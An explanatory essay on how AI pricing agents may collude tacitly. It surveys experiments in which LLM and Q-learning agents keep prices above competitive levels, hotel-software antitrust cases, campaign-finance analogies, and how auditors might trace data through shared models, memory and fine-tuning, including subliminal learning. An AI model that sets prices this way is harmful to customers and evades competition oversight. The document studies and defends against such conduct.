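Economists usually define collusion by what firms do rather than how they came to do it. Chassang and Ortner describe a definition under which firms collude when they sustain prices above the competitive level by rewarding high prices and punishing price cuts. Rivals can do this without communicating. The economist Joseph Harrington calls the resulting gap in the law the "conscious parallelism loophole".

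Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued in 1962 that parallel pricing should not be illegal without an agreement. He said that a firm with few rivals acts rationally when it considers how they will respond to its prices, just as a wheat farmer does when accepting the market price. Turner also doubted that courts had a useful remedy, since they would have to either order the firm to act irrationally by ignoring its rivals or regulate prices themselves.

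Stephen Breyer made a similar point as an appeals judge. He thought such pricing was undesirable, but that it was nearly impossible to devise a remedy courts could enforce.

Posner, then a law professor, replied to Turner in 1969 that sellers in a market with few competitors are not forced to keep prices high, because each can still choose to cut its own price. He argued that a seller that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is in effect making an offer, which its rivals accept by raising theirs. He thought the law could treat this as an agreement and deter it with penalties, as it does with a cartel. As a judge, however, he ruled in 2015 for mobile carriers accused of fixing the price of text messages, because the evidence was consistent with tacit collusion, which existing law did not prohibit.

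Louis Kaplow, an economist and law professor at Harvard, has argued since 2011 that courts focus too much on communication. Customers pay the same high price whether sellers negotiated it or reached it by watching one another. Sellers also have the least need to talk when conditions make collusion easiest, so a rule that requires proof of communication may be least effective in the most dangerous cases. Kaplow would have courts look more directly at whether firms have together kept prices high, while weighing the risk of deterring legitimate business.

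Posner and Kaplow are persuasive about the harm, but their approach requires courts to estimate what the competitive price would have been. Courts find this hard, and a mistake could punish a firm that raised its prices only because its costs rose.

Turner's objection about remedies is weaker for AI agents, because an operator can change an agent's instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Two agents told to value future profits settled on prices 57 percent above the competitive level. When the instructions also told them to avoid collusion, they settled 29 percent below that level, barely above cost. The added instruction prevented collusion, but few businesses could survive on such prices. According to the paper, verifying that firms use such instructions is also impractical at present.

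### Concerted practices in Europe

EU competition law prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Dyestuffs* case (1972), the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but "knowingly substitutes practical cooperation between them for the risks of competition". Firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do, but they may not have contact that reveals their intended conduct to a rival or influences what the rival will do.

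The court also presumes that firms that exchange such information and stay in the market use it. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), it held that even one meeting could be enough. This brings the European rule closer to the campaign-finance test. If the European rule applied to agents, an auditor who found that one agent had told a rival its next price could presume that the information affected the rival's decision, and the rival's operator would have to show otherwise.

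The rule still does not cover tacit collusion without contact. In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the court held that parallel conduct proves a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation, and it found that the market's structure could explain the producers' parallel prices. The CMA applies a UK prohibition with the same wording, but says it can use its separate power to investigate markets to deal with coordination without having to prove a common understanding.

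### High prices without an agreement

Until recently the loophole may have mattered less because people find tacit collusion difficult. Chassang and Ortner point out that failed attempts are costly and that experiments show how much communication helps people cooperate. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes how US law has relied for over a century on the idea that banning backroom deals should keep prices fair, but learning algorithms put that idea in doubt.

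Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello gave the first influential demonstration in 2020, using a simple method called Q-learning. The program keeps a score for every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It usually picks the price with the highest score but sometimes tries another at random. After each round it updates the score of the price it chose:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

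Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future profit. The formula has no term for cooperation. Two such programs, unable to communicate, still learned to charge more than the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with low prices for a while, and then both returned to the higher level.

Other researchers dispute what this shows. Lee cites work suggesting that prices can stay high without any threat of punishment, because the programs have not tried enough alternatives. The method also needed a very long training period, and competitors could exploit it.

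In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested language models, which come already trained. They had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits. They could not send messages, and their instructions did not suggest colluding or say that the rival was a computer.

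The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One added a warning not to undermine profitability, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the instructions with the warning led to higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. When the researchers asked agents given the warning, they also answered that lower prices sell more, so missing information doesn't explain the difference.

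Fish and colleagues then tested whether fear of a price war was partly responsible. They returned each run to an early round, replaced one agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set a price again. The new prices were substantially higher than the originals. Agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, though this effect faded over several rounds. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

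An operator who copied either set of instructions would not appear to have conspired. The agents had a motive and passed up chances to undercut, but any two profit-seeking sellers might do the same. There was no invitation to accept and no exchange of assurances, so the evidence does not tend to exclude independent action. Fish and colleagues quote a warning from Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, that "'The model did it' is not compliance." The warning gives companies good reason to understand their software, but it is not evidence of an agreement.

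The experiments also suggest that parallel high prices are weaker evidence of a secret deal between operators when agents set the prices than when people do, because agents may often reach such prices without a deal.

### When the agents differ

Real rivals may use different models, data and instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* starts from a standard result about when a high price can last. Let C be a seller's profit per round at the high price, D its profit in the round when it undercuts, and N its profit once competition returns. Undercutting does not pay if the seller's discount factor, the weight it gives to next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least:

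(D − C) / (D − N)

With the profits from Lee's market, the required weight is (0.34 − 0.20) / (0.34 − 0.08), or about 0.54. Every seller has to be at least this patient, so one impatient seller can break the arrangement. Poor information also makes undercutting safer. If rivals have only a one-in-four chance of noticing a price cut, the required weight rises to about 0.82.

The paper tested these predictions with agents built on an open model from DeepSeek, running each set-up ten times. Two patient agents settled at an average price of 1.80, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. This 22 percent rise over the competitive price fell to 7 percent when only one agent could see its rival's past prices, and to 10 percent when one agent was told to pursue only immediate profit. When a large model was paired with a smaller one, the price still rose by 21 percent,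 but the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

The paper also concludes that adding sellers breaks up collusion, with prices 11 percent too high with four agents and 3 percent with five. These figures probably understate the overpricing, because they use the competitive price for two sellers throughout, and that price falls as sellers are added. Lee, using the same demand settings, puts it at 1.33 for four sellers. The four agents' average price of 1.63 was about 23 percent above that, much the same as for two agents. A similar calculation for five gives about 15 percent. However, the five agents did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds.

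The GPT-5-mini results are another reason for caution. Unequal patience reduced the model's price rise from 57 to 36 percent, and unequal data reduced it to 42 percent, but both were still well above the rise with two identical DeepSeek agents. This test had only five runs of each set-up.

Lee's results on mixing models are not reassuring either. Markets with one agent from each of four companies captured only 2 percent of the extra profit available to a monopolist, compared with an average of 40 percent when all four sellers used the same model. But the difference was not statistically significant after correcting for testing several mixtures. Markets split between Gemini and Claude reached 92 percent, more than either model achieved alone.

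Mixed markets also make it harder to assign blame. Gemini tended to raise prices first, but it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that priced slightly below it. An auditor looking for the agent that raised prices would suspect a different operator than an auditor looking for the agent that profited most.

### The two tests compared

The table compares existing US law on coordinated election advertising and on price-fixing. Neither is settled law for AI agents.

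| | Campaign-finance test | Antitrust test |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Not required. Acting on a campaign's request can be enough. | Required, but courts can infer it from circumstances. |
| Awareness | No shared understanding needed. A vendor may pass on plans without the campaign's knowledge. | Each participant must knowingly join a common scheme. Knowing a rival's prices is not enough. |
| Use of private information | Central to several conduct standards if the information is material to the advertisement. A request needs none. | Can support an inference of agreement, but an exchange is not automatically illegal. |
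| Harm | No proof of corruption needed in the individual case. The payment counts as a contribution. | No proof of market harm needed for price-fixing between rivals. Customers who seek damages must show their own losses. |
| Who is liable | The group that pays, if the contribution is illegal. The campaign may also be liable for accepting it, but not if the only link is a shared vendor or former employee. | Every firm that joined the agreement, and individuals in criminal cases. A firm that only followed its rivals' prices is not liable. |

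## Checking for a shared supplier

A company that works for two rivals can link them even if they never communicate. Such links are common among AI agents because many operators buy their models, data and software from the same few companies. Neither campaign-finance law nor antitrust law treats a shared supplier alone as proof of coordination.

### The common-vendor standard

In the federal rule on coordinated advertising, a common vendor is a supplier that works for both an outside group and a campaign. An advertisement meets the standard only if all three elements listed in the eCFR are present.

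The outside group must have hired the vendor to create, produce or distribute the advertisement, so a company that only cleans the group's offices doesn't qualify.

The vendor, or one of its owners, officers or employees, must also have worked for the campaign in the previous 120 days. (Work for the candidate's opponent or for a party committee counts too.) That work must have included at least one of nine services:

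- developing media strategy, including choosing or buying advertising slots
- selecting audiences
- polling
- fundraising
- developing the content of a public communication
- producing a public communication
- identifying voters, or developing voter, mailing or donor lists
- selecting staff, contractors or subcontractors
- consulting, or otherwise giving political or media advice

Most of these are jobs in which a supplier is likely to learn what a campaign intends to do.

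Finally, the vendor must use material information from the campaign or pass it to the group. This can be information about the campaign's plans, projects, activities or needs, or information the vendor used earlier in serving the campaign. Information from a public source doesn't count.

The word "use" makes this element broader than a ban on leaks. Suppose a media buyer works for both a campaign and a super PAC. It knows from its campaign work that the campaign will stop advertising in Cleveland on Friday, so it books Cleveland slots for the super PAC starting Saturday without explaining why. The buyer has used the information even though the super PAC learned nothing. If the buyer had found the gap in published station records, the standard would not apply.

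Sharing a vendor is never enough to prove coordination. An investigator who finds that both sides hired the same media buyer still has to show what the buyer did with its knowledge of them. The vendor can defend itself by showing that it had a firewall, an enforced barrier between the teams serving different clients.

The campaign is also protected if the only link is something the vendor did. In that case, it has not accepted a contribution and has nothing to report. It becomes responsible only if it also made a request, took part in decisions about the advertisement or held a substantial discussion with the group. The payment still counts as a contribution by the group, so the same advertisement can be illegal for the group but not for the campaign.

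No regulator or court has applied this standard to suppliers of AI agents. If one did, the first two elements would rule out very little, because two operators chosen at random may well use models from the same developer. A platform that borrowed the standard could write its own list of services that expose a client's plans, such as setting prices, forecasting demand or writing an agent's instructions, and leave out services such as payment processing. Most of the auditor's work would still be tracing information.

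The protection for campaigns would also be worth borrowing. If a supplier gives an operator's maximum bid to a rival, the operator is usually a victim, so an auditor should report the leak separately from any finding about who arranged it. Leaked price plans are different, because a seller may profit when its rivals learn that it intends to keep its price high. The auditor should therefore check whether the operator knew of the leak and kept using the supplier.

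### Hubs, spokes and rims

Antitrust lawyers describe a conspiracy through a common partner as a wheel. The partner, often a supplier, is the hub, the rivals that deal with it are the spokes, and an agreement among the rivals is the rim. The Third Circuit explains that courts treat the arrangement as automatically illegal only if the plaintiff shows the rim. In *Interstate Circuit*, the cinema manager was the hub, the film distributors were the spokes, and the list of addressees on his letter helped prove the agreement among the distributors.

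Without a rim, the contracts are only separate agreements with the same company. A plaintiff can still challenge them under the "rule of reason", in which a court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but must first show that the contracts restrain competition at all.

Two lawsuits over the same hotel software show how much depends on the rim, the agreement among the competitors themselves. Cendyn sells a pricing program called GuestRev, which recommends room rates at least once a day. Hotels feed it detailed data on their prices and occupancy, and can let the program upload its recommended rates automatically. An employee who wants to charge a different rate needs "override permissions".

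### Las Vegas: separate licences

Guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued Cendyn and the hotels' operators. They first claimed that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use Cendyn's software and follow its recommendations. On appeal, they dropped that claim and argued only that the hotels' separate licences, taken together, had raised prices.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. Each licence required Cendyn to supply software and the hotel to pay for it, but left the hotel free to set its own prices and use other companies' software as well. A hotel might often follow the software's price recommendations because it trusted them or found them convenient.

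The court compared Cendyn to a firm that researches what hotel guests want. Several hotels might buy the research, learn that gamblers like to sleep late, and start charging extra for a late check-out. Prices would rise, but each hotel would be just as keen to win the others' guests. If the law forbade this, a business could not hire the best adviser once a rival had.

The judges limited their ruling in two footnotes that matter for AI agents. In one, they wrote that the analysis "might change" if Cendyn had shared each hotel's confidential information with the others, which the plaintiffs had not alleged. In the other, they left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party binding control over its prices. An agent that sets prices without human approval is closer to that situation than a program whose recommendations a manager can reject.

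In *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, Hovenkamp argues that the decision "seems quite wrong", pointing out that the hotels could run the software on autopilot and accepted its prices most of the time. His objection carries some weight because the court relied on an antitrust treatise he co-wrote when it described the licences as ordinary sales contracts. But acceptance rates alone don't refute the court's point, since a hotel can follow good advice without caring who else receives it.

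### Atlantic City: pooled data

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels sued over the same software and kept the claim that the hotels had conspired. A federal trial judge in New Jersey dismissed the case in 2024, concluding that the alleged conspiracy lacked a "rim", meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves. The hotels had signed up at different times over fourteen years and kept the final say on prices, and in her reading the complaint did not allege that Cendyn pooled their data.

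The Third Circuit reversed that decision on July 29, 2026. At this stage a court must assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true. They alleged that the software processed each hotel's current private data together with its competitors' and that the hotels accepted the resulting rates about 90 percent of the time. Cendyn allegedly told hotels to override a rate only in "need and extreme circumstances" and scored each hotel on how often it did so. In 2022 the hotels rented 5 percent fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25 percent more for them.

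The court inferred the rim, meaning the agreement among the hotels, from what they allegedly understood. Each hotel allegedly knew that the pricing recommendations it received drew on private data from all of them, and that the others knew this too. Each could therefore keep its rates high without fearing that the others would undercut it. Cendyn had allegedly told the hotels that if they all adopted the software, each would benefit from the others' data and get much higher prices. One of its executives had publicly urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

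The fourteen-year spread didn't persuade the judges. The complaint was about what the hotels did from mid-2018, when all of them were using the software. A learning system might be able to coordinate prices only after enough rivals had supplied data. An auditor of AI agents should likewise find out when a supplier began combining its clients' data, which may be years after the first contract.

It also did not matter that the hotels could override the rates, because firms that agree on prices have fixed them even if they sometimes depart from the agreement. The court added that the case might well fail if the hotels had routinely charged other rates.

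The International Center for Law & Economics, which supported the hotels, had asked whether petrol stations using the same Excel pricing formulas would also be breaking the law. The court answered that the complaint described much more than identical spreadsheets, because private information went from the hotels to Cendyn and came back as recommended prices. It borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission: if "a guy named Bob" isn't allowed to collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either.

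By this reasoning, a shared base model that receives no private data from clients is closer to the spreadsheet, and a pricing service that combines its clients' data is closer to Bob.

The weakest part of the opinion concerns the hotels' motives. Casino-hotels make much of their money from gambling, so the court expected a hotel with empty rooms to cut its rates and bring in more gamblers. It could think of "no other explanation" than collusion when hotels didn't. But the plaintiffs in *Gibson* had similarly complained that the software moved hotels from filling rooms to maximising profit, and the Ninth Circuit replied that firms normally maximise profit. Rising costs could also explain some of the increase after the pandemic. The Atlantic City plaintiffs will need to address these explanations later, but to survive dismissal they only had to make an agreement plausible.

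### Whether the two rulings conflict

Law firms disagree about whether the Las Vegas and Atlantic City decisions conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) describes a split between the courts in nearly identical cases, and Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict that could lead to Supreme Court review. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions are largely reconcilable because the Las Vegas plaintiffs abandoned their conspiracy claim, while the Atlantic City plaintiffs alleged data pooling and made stronger allegations that hotels felt bound to follow the recommendations.

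Arnold & Porter is right about the legal rules. The Ninth Circuit assumed that the hotels had not agreed with each other and that Cendyn had not shared their secrets. It said that an agreement to follow Cendyn's recommendations would undoubtedly be illegal. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* accordingly describes the Third Circuit's later decision as the first from an appeals court to directly address what a complaint about a hub-and-spoke pricing algorithm must contain.

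The factual differences are smaller. The Las Vegas complaint also included the 90 percent figure and the override permissions. The figure came from Cendyn's marketing, and the Ninth Circuit noted that nobody had established how often the Las Vegas hotels themselves followed the software. It is also unclear whether the New Jersey complaint alleged pooling, because the judge there and the Third Circuit read it differently.

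An auditor should compare each recommended price with the price the operator charged, rather than rely on the supplier's advertised acceptance rate. The comparison is especially useful on days when the operator had spare stock and a lower price would probably have won business. Frequent acceptance on those days is harder to explain as ordinary trust in good advice.

The Las Vegas case is over. The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* describes an October 2025 brief urging the full court to rehear the case, but the panel's ruling stood. The Supreme Court declined to take the case on April 20, 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). Such a refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the ruling.

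The Third Circuit sent the Atlantic City case back to the trial court, where the plaintiffs will have to support their allegations with evidence. The appeals court made no finding about how the software works, and it held that the plaintiffs did not have to explain a proprietary algorithm before they had a chance to see Cendyn's documents. Trial courts elsewhere remain divided. Arnold & Porter cites two that let claims over rental-pricing software proceed and an Illinois court that in March 2026 dismissed a case against the travel-technology company Amadeus.

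### When the platform sends the proposal

The EU's Court of Justice considered a more open hub in *Eturas* (2016). Lithuanian travel agencies sold trips through a shared online booking system. In August 2009 the system's administrator announced a 3 percent cap on online discounts through its internal mailbox. The administrator then changed the software so that agencies had to take extra steps to offer larger discounts. Lithuania's competition authority penalised the company behind the system and thirty agencies, some of which said they had never read the message.

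The court held that sending a message does not prove that its recipients knew its contents. To conclude otherwise would violate the presumption of innocence. A national court could presume that an agency knew of the message if other objective and consistent evidence supported that conclusion, but the agency had to be able to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that it had not received the message or had opened it only much later.

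An agency that knew of the cap could be presumed to have taken part in the plan unless it had publicly distanced itself from it, reported it to the authorities or produced other evidence to the contrary, such as proof that it had regularly given discounts above 3 percent.

The court's problem is easier to solve with AI agents, though its ruling wasn't about them. If a platform sends a notice to every agent's inbox, a complete log shows whether the software loaded the notice into the model's input before the agent set its next price. The log doesn't show whether anyone working for the operator knew about the notice, so the auditor should check that separately. If the platform also automatically caps discounts, identical discounts add little evidence, because the agents had no choice. An agent's behaviour is more informative where it could easily have offered a bigger discount.

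### A checklist of layers

An AI agent has several suppliers, and two operators may share some but not others. The table lists what to look for at each layer. It applies the legal questions about information and agreement to agents, but it is not a legal test. Fine-tuning is further training of a base model for a particular job. A system prompt is the standing instructions the model receives before each task. An integrator is a company that assembles an agent from these parts and often runs it for the operator.

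| Layer | What two agents share | What could pass between operators | Records that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The trained model and its general habits | A client's private data, if the developer trains on it | Exact model version and dates of use, data-sharing settings, the developer's terms |
| Fine-tuning | Extra training for a task such as bidding | Patterns from one client's past decisions | Sources of the training data, the version each client received, client consents |
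| System prompt | Standing instructions or a template | Targets or rules taken from another client | Every version of the text, its author, the date of each change |
| Tool or data provider | Forecasts, price feeds or recommendations | Rivals' current prices, stock or plans | Requests and the answers returned, a list of the provider's data sources |
| Integrator | Staff, default settings and update schedules | Anything the integrator can see | Client list, staff assignments, access logs, records of overrides |

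Product names don't reliably show whether two agents share a base model. Two operators may use different versions of a model under the same name. Models sold under different names may also have more in common than their names suggest, because developers often train a model on the outputs of a competitor's stronger one. Cao and Hu (2026) suggest in *LLM Collusion* that pricing habits can spread this way. Choosing a smaller model from the same family is also a weak safeguard against coordination. In the simulations in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, a larger model tended to set the high price and a smaller one tended to follow it.

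Shared models can harm customers even when firms exchange no secrets. Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, analysed firms that offer each customer an individual price. If the firms train on similar data or use similar pre-trained models, their predictions about customers become correlated, and higher correlation leaves customers worse off. They stress that the legality of this correlation depends on how it arose, so the auditor needs to know which layer produced it.

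Fine-tuning can pass private information between clients even if their agents never exchange messages. Suppose a vendor fine-tunes one bidding model on the records of all its clients. If one client always stops bidding at 80 percent of what it thinks an item is worth, the model may learn to bid slightly above that level against it. Other clients would benefit from the first client's private limits without seeing its records. The auditor should ask whose data was used to train each version, since a vendor may have kept its clients' live data separate and still trained on all of it.

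A shared system prompt usually contains no confidential information, but it can push prices in the same direction. When Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-5.2 sellers the same warning against undermining profitability, the average price was about 70 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A vendor that gives every client the same template could produce a similar result without intending to coordinate them. An instruction that refers to the vendor's other clients, such as "match the rates our partners use", would be much stronger evidence of a link.

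The auditor has to separate a data provider's public sources from its private ones. Cendyn's tools in Las Vegas included one that collected competitors' public prices, which any hotel could have looked up. Even an average can reveal a private figure. If a provider reports that two sellers' average planned price is 105, the seller that plans to charge 100 can work out that the other plans to charge 110. The auditor therefore needs both records of the provider's answers and a list of the clients whose data went into them.

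The integrator often sees every other layer. It may write the system prompts, choose the data feeds and decide when all its clients' agents switch to a new model. One of its employees could also copy settings that worked for one client into another client's agent. The auditor should collect what the integrator told its clients as well as its technical records. In the Atlantic City case, the plaintiffs based much of the alleged rim (the agreement among the competing casino-hotels) on what Cendyn said about its other users.

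For most pairs of agents, it makes sense to check integrators and data providers first, because current private information is most likely to pass through them. Sharing a base model is so common that it is weak evidence of coordination. If two agents share a supplier that receives private data from one operator, the auditor should trace whether the data could have reached the other agent, and then whether it changed any of that agent's decisions.

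### How a shared model might learn to keep prices high

Cao and Hu describe a way in which a base model could raise prices without anyone passing on a rival's plans. Theirs is a mathematical model, and they did not test it on a real language model. Two sellers ask the same AI whether to charge a high or a low price, and each follows its advice. Their profits depend on a number r between 1 and 2, which sets how rewarding high prices are:

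- If both charge the high price, each earns 2r.
- If both charge the low price, each earns 2.
- If they differ, the cheaper seller earns 2 + r and the dearer one earns r.

With r = 1.5, each seller earns 3 if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the seller charging the low price earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller does better with the low price whatever its rival does, so two independent sellers would both charge it.

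Two further numbers describe the AI. Its propensity, θ, is the chance that it is inclined towards high prices in a given round. This inclination is the same for both sellers. Its output fidelity, ρ, is the chance that the advice a seller receives matches the inclination, and it ranges from 0.5 (pure noise) to 1. The chance that both sellers hear "high" is:

θρ² + (1 − θ)(1 − ρ)²

After each batch of rounds, the developer retrains the AI on the results. If high-price advice has earned more on average than low-price advice, θ goes up. Otherwise it goes down.

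Suppose θ starts at 0.5. With a fidelity of 0.85, the sellers receive the same advice about 75 percent of the time. High-price advice then earns 2.62 on average and low-price advice 2.38, so retraining makes the AI favour high prices more. With a fidelity of 0.7, the sellers receive different advice more often, and when they do, the seller advised to price high loses sales to the other. High-price advice now earns 2.37 on average and low-price advice 2.63, so retraining pushes prices down.

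The main result is that the market's behaviour changes at a critical level of fidelity:

critical ρ = ½ × (1 + √((2 − r) / r))

For r = 1.5, the threshold fidelity is about 0.79. Below that, the AI always ends up recommending low prices, and above it, the outcome depends on where θ starts. At a fidelity of 0.85, θ tends towards 0.85 if it starts above about 0.15, and towards zero if it starts lower. If fidelity is perfect, prices end up high for any starting θ between 0 and 1.

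At a fidelity of 0.85, the two sellers charge different prices in about a quarter of rounds, even when the AI has settled on mostly high prices. An auditor who looks only for identical prices could miss the pattern.

Larger batches make the high-price outcome more likely when θ starts above the dividing line, because each retraining depends less on chance. Cao and Hu ran 20 simulations for each batch size, with a fidelity of 0.85 and θ starting at 0.5. Prices ended up high in 15 percent of runs when the AI retrained after every round, 70 percent with batches of 4 rounds, 95 percent with 16, and 100 percent with 64.

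They argue that ordinary business practice pushes firms towards the dangerous range. Firms want consistent prices, so they reduce the randomness in a model's answers, which raises fidelity. Developers release major updates only every 6 to 12 months, which makes the batches large.

The result depends heavily on how the AI learns. High-price advice looks profitable mainly because the rival has usually received the same advice. If the developer calculated what each seller would have earned by changing its own price while its rival's stayed the same, low prices would always look more profitable. Another limitation is that the simulations cover 1,000 retrainings, which would take centuries at the current rate of major releases, although one real retraining might change a model far more than one simulated step.

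The developer must also be able to see both sellers' prices and some sign of their profits. To show that this is realistic, Cao and Hu point out that Google uses people's Gemini conversations for training by default and that Anthropic made sharing the default in 2025. But Anthropic's change applied to its consumer terms, so it is weak evidence about a business with its own contract. xAI's programme is closer to the case Cao and Hu describe, because it pays developers in credits to share their data and doesn't let them withdraw later.

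The model also leaves out much of what a real agent would know. The sellers do not share their own sales history with the AI, so it has no reason to give them different advice. The model has only two sellers, and Cao and Hu do not know whether more would make high prices easier or harder to sustain. Their model does allow for sellers that sometimes ignore the advice, which has the same effect as lower fidelity.

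A revised version of Cao and Hu's *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (2026) concludes that using different AI providers, adding noise or following the AI's advice less often all push a market towards competition. Using different providers may not reliably do so, since markets with several companies' models were not reliably more competitive in Lee's simulations.

An auditor can check the feedback part of this theory by reading the developer's training-data policy and each operator's account settings, which show whether the developer could have learned from both sellers' results. If it could not, the loop that Cao and Hu describe can't have raised the prices. The two agents might still share any tendency towards high prices that the model had when the operators bought it.

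## Checking for information carried from one client to another

Someone who leaves one side to work for the other can also carry information between them. The campaign-finance regulation has a separate standard for this case. A similar problem arises when a supplier moves an AI agent, or part of one, from one operator to another.

### The former-employee standard

The eCFR text sets a two-part test. Whoever pays for the advertisement, or someone who works for them, must have been an employee or independent contractor of the candidate, the candidate's opponent or a party committee during the previous 120 days. That former employee or contractor must also have used material information from the campaign or passed it to the payer. As with vendors, information from a public source doesn't count.

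If a campaign's data analyst joins a super PAC and aims its advertisements at the counties the campaign had privately ranked as its weakest, using the ranking meets the former-employee standard, even if the analyst tells nobody about it. The same is true for a vendor. But the common-vendor standard applies only to a list of services, while the former-employee standard has no such list, so it covers a driver who overheard a strategy call as well as a pollster.

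Changing jobs is not itself coordination, but a former campaign employee can meet the former-employee standard without still acting for the campaign. The Federal Election Commission (2006) considered limiting the vendor and former-employee standards to people who were still a campaign's agents, and decided against it. This matters for AI because an AI agent that a supplier has reassigned no longer acts for its first operator but may still hold that operator's information.

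### How the window became 120 days

The 2003 rule covered anyone who had worked for the campaign during the current election cycle, which for a Senate seat lasts six years. Consultants told the FEC that this effectively banned employment. Some vendors turned down work early in a cycle so they could still work for a candidate later, and committees spent time checking whether the people they wanted to hire were "tainted".

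In 2006 the Federal Election Commission cut the period to 120 days, mainly because campaign plans go out of date quickly. It cited its own rule for valuing opinion polls, under which a poll loses 95 percent of its value after 60 days and all of it after 180. It also specified that the period starts on the person's last day of work for the campaign, not the day an advertisement runs. If the person does any more work, even to finish an old project, the 120 days start again.

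Christopher Shays, a congressman who had sponsored the 2002 campaign-finance act, challenged the change in court. In *Shays v. FEC* (2008), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that the agency had not justified the new 120-day figure or explained why it was long enough to prevent evasion. Some information, such as a state-by-state master plan or a list of donors, stays useful for more than four months. Even the polling rule treated a poll as having some value for 180 days. A senior member of a presidential campaign could leave after an early primary, wait 120 days, and then use the candidate's lists and long-term strategy at an outside group for the whole general election.

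The court did not rule out 120 days, so the FEC could keep the figure if it found better reasons. According to its explanation in the Federal Register (2010), it asked for data on how long campaign information stays useful, but nobody had any. It also found none in the research literature and doubted that a meaningful study was possible. It kept the 120 days, relying instead on campaign professionals, most of whom said that almost nothing stays useful for longer than that. One said that someone who missed a single weekly meeting could find the plan completely changed. Others said that campaigns show their master plans to the press and that much of the information in donor lists is public.

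One commissioner, Walther, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Steven T. Walther* that commenters' opinions are not empirical evidence and that nothing new in the record answered the court's point about information that keeps its value.

Walther was right about the evidence. The FEC also argued that no problem had come to light in the four years since the change, but using older information was legal under the new rule, so few people had reason to report it. The D.C. Circuit had already rejected a similar argument about advertisements that ran outside the regulated period before an election.

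The FEC's stronger argument, given in the Federal Register, is that the window works as a screening device, sparing investigators from deciding whether every old piece of information was material. A screen can be useful without being exact, but an auditor who borrows the idea should set the period by type of information, since a planned discount may be useless to know about after a week while a formula for calculating bids can stay useful for years.

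### Memory, prompts and fine-tuning

By analogy, the former employee would be any part of an AI agent that worked for one operator and then works for another.

Persistent memory is the most obvious carrier. Many agents write notes to a file or database and read them back in later sessions. If a supplier reassigns an agent without clearing its notes, the agent may be able to look up the old client's plans word for word while working for the new one. Even a short note can matter, as the single sentence about price wars did in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Memory is also the easiest carrier to check, because an auditor can read the notes and check the logs to see whether the agent loaded them before making a decision.

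Prompts and configuration files can carry information when an integrator builds a new client's agent by copying an existing client's. A line such as "start discounting when stock passes 412 units" reveals the first client's rule, and the second client's agent may follow it. Standing instructions also influence prices, so a copied file could pass on a pricing habit even if it contained no secret. The auditor should compare the two files and look for odd details they share, such as a misspelling or an unusual threshold. Shared wording from the vendor's standard template is much weaker evidence that one client's file was copied for the other.

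Fine-tuning is harder to inspect because the information ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In one experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), models trained repeatedly on the same 10,000 number sequences could reproduce them after a few passes. Models can learn skills just as quickly. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a Nemotron model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 9.8 to 80.9 percent after two passes through training data for that task. Neither experiment used a client's business records, but both suggest that a vendor should not build one client's model on top of another's. An auditor would need to know which version of the model the vendor started from and whose data went into each later round of training.

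Like the vendor standard, the former-employee standard covers material information that the person used in serving the campaign. By analogy, an agent tuned on a client's past bids could be using that client's information even if it can't state any of those bids.

### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. A vendor might train a new client's agent on text from an existing client's agent after removing every name and price. Experiments on "subliminal learning" show that a student can still pick up the teacher's tendencies after this kind of cleaning.

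Feng and colleagues describe the standard design, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025:

1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves an animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune the student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on those numbers. It never sees the instruction about cats.
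4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues reliably found this effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, so it is not limited to small research models.

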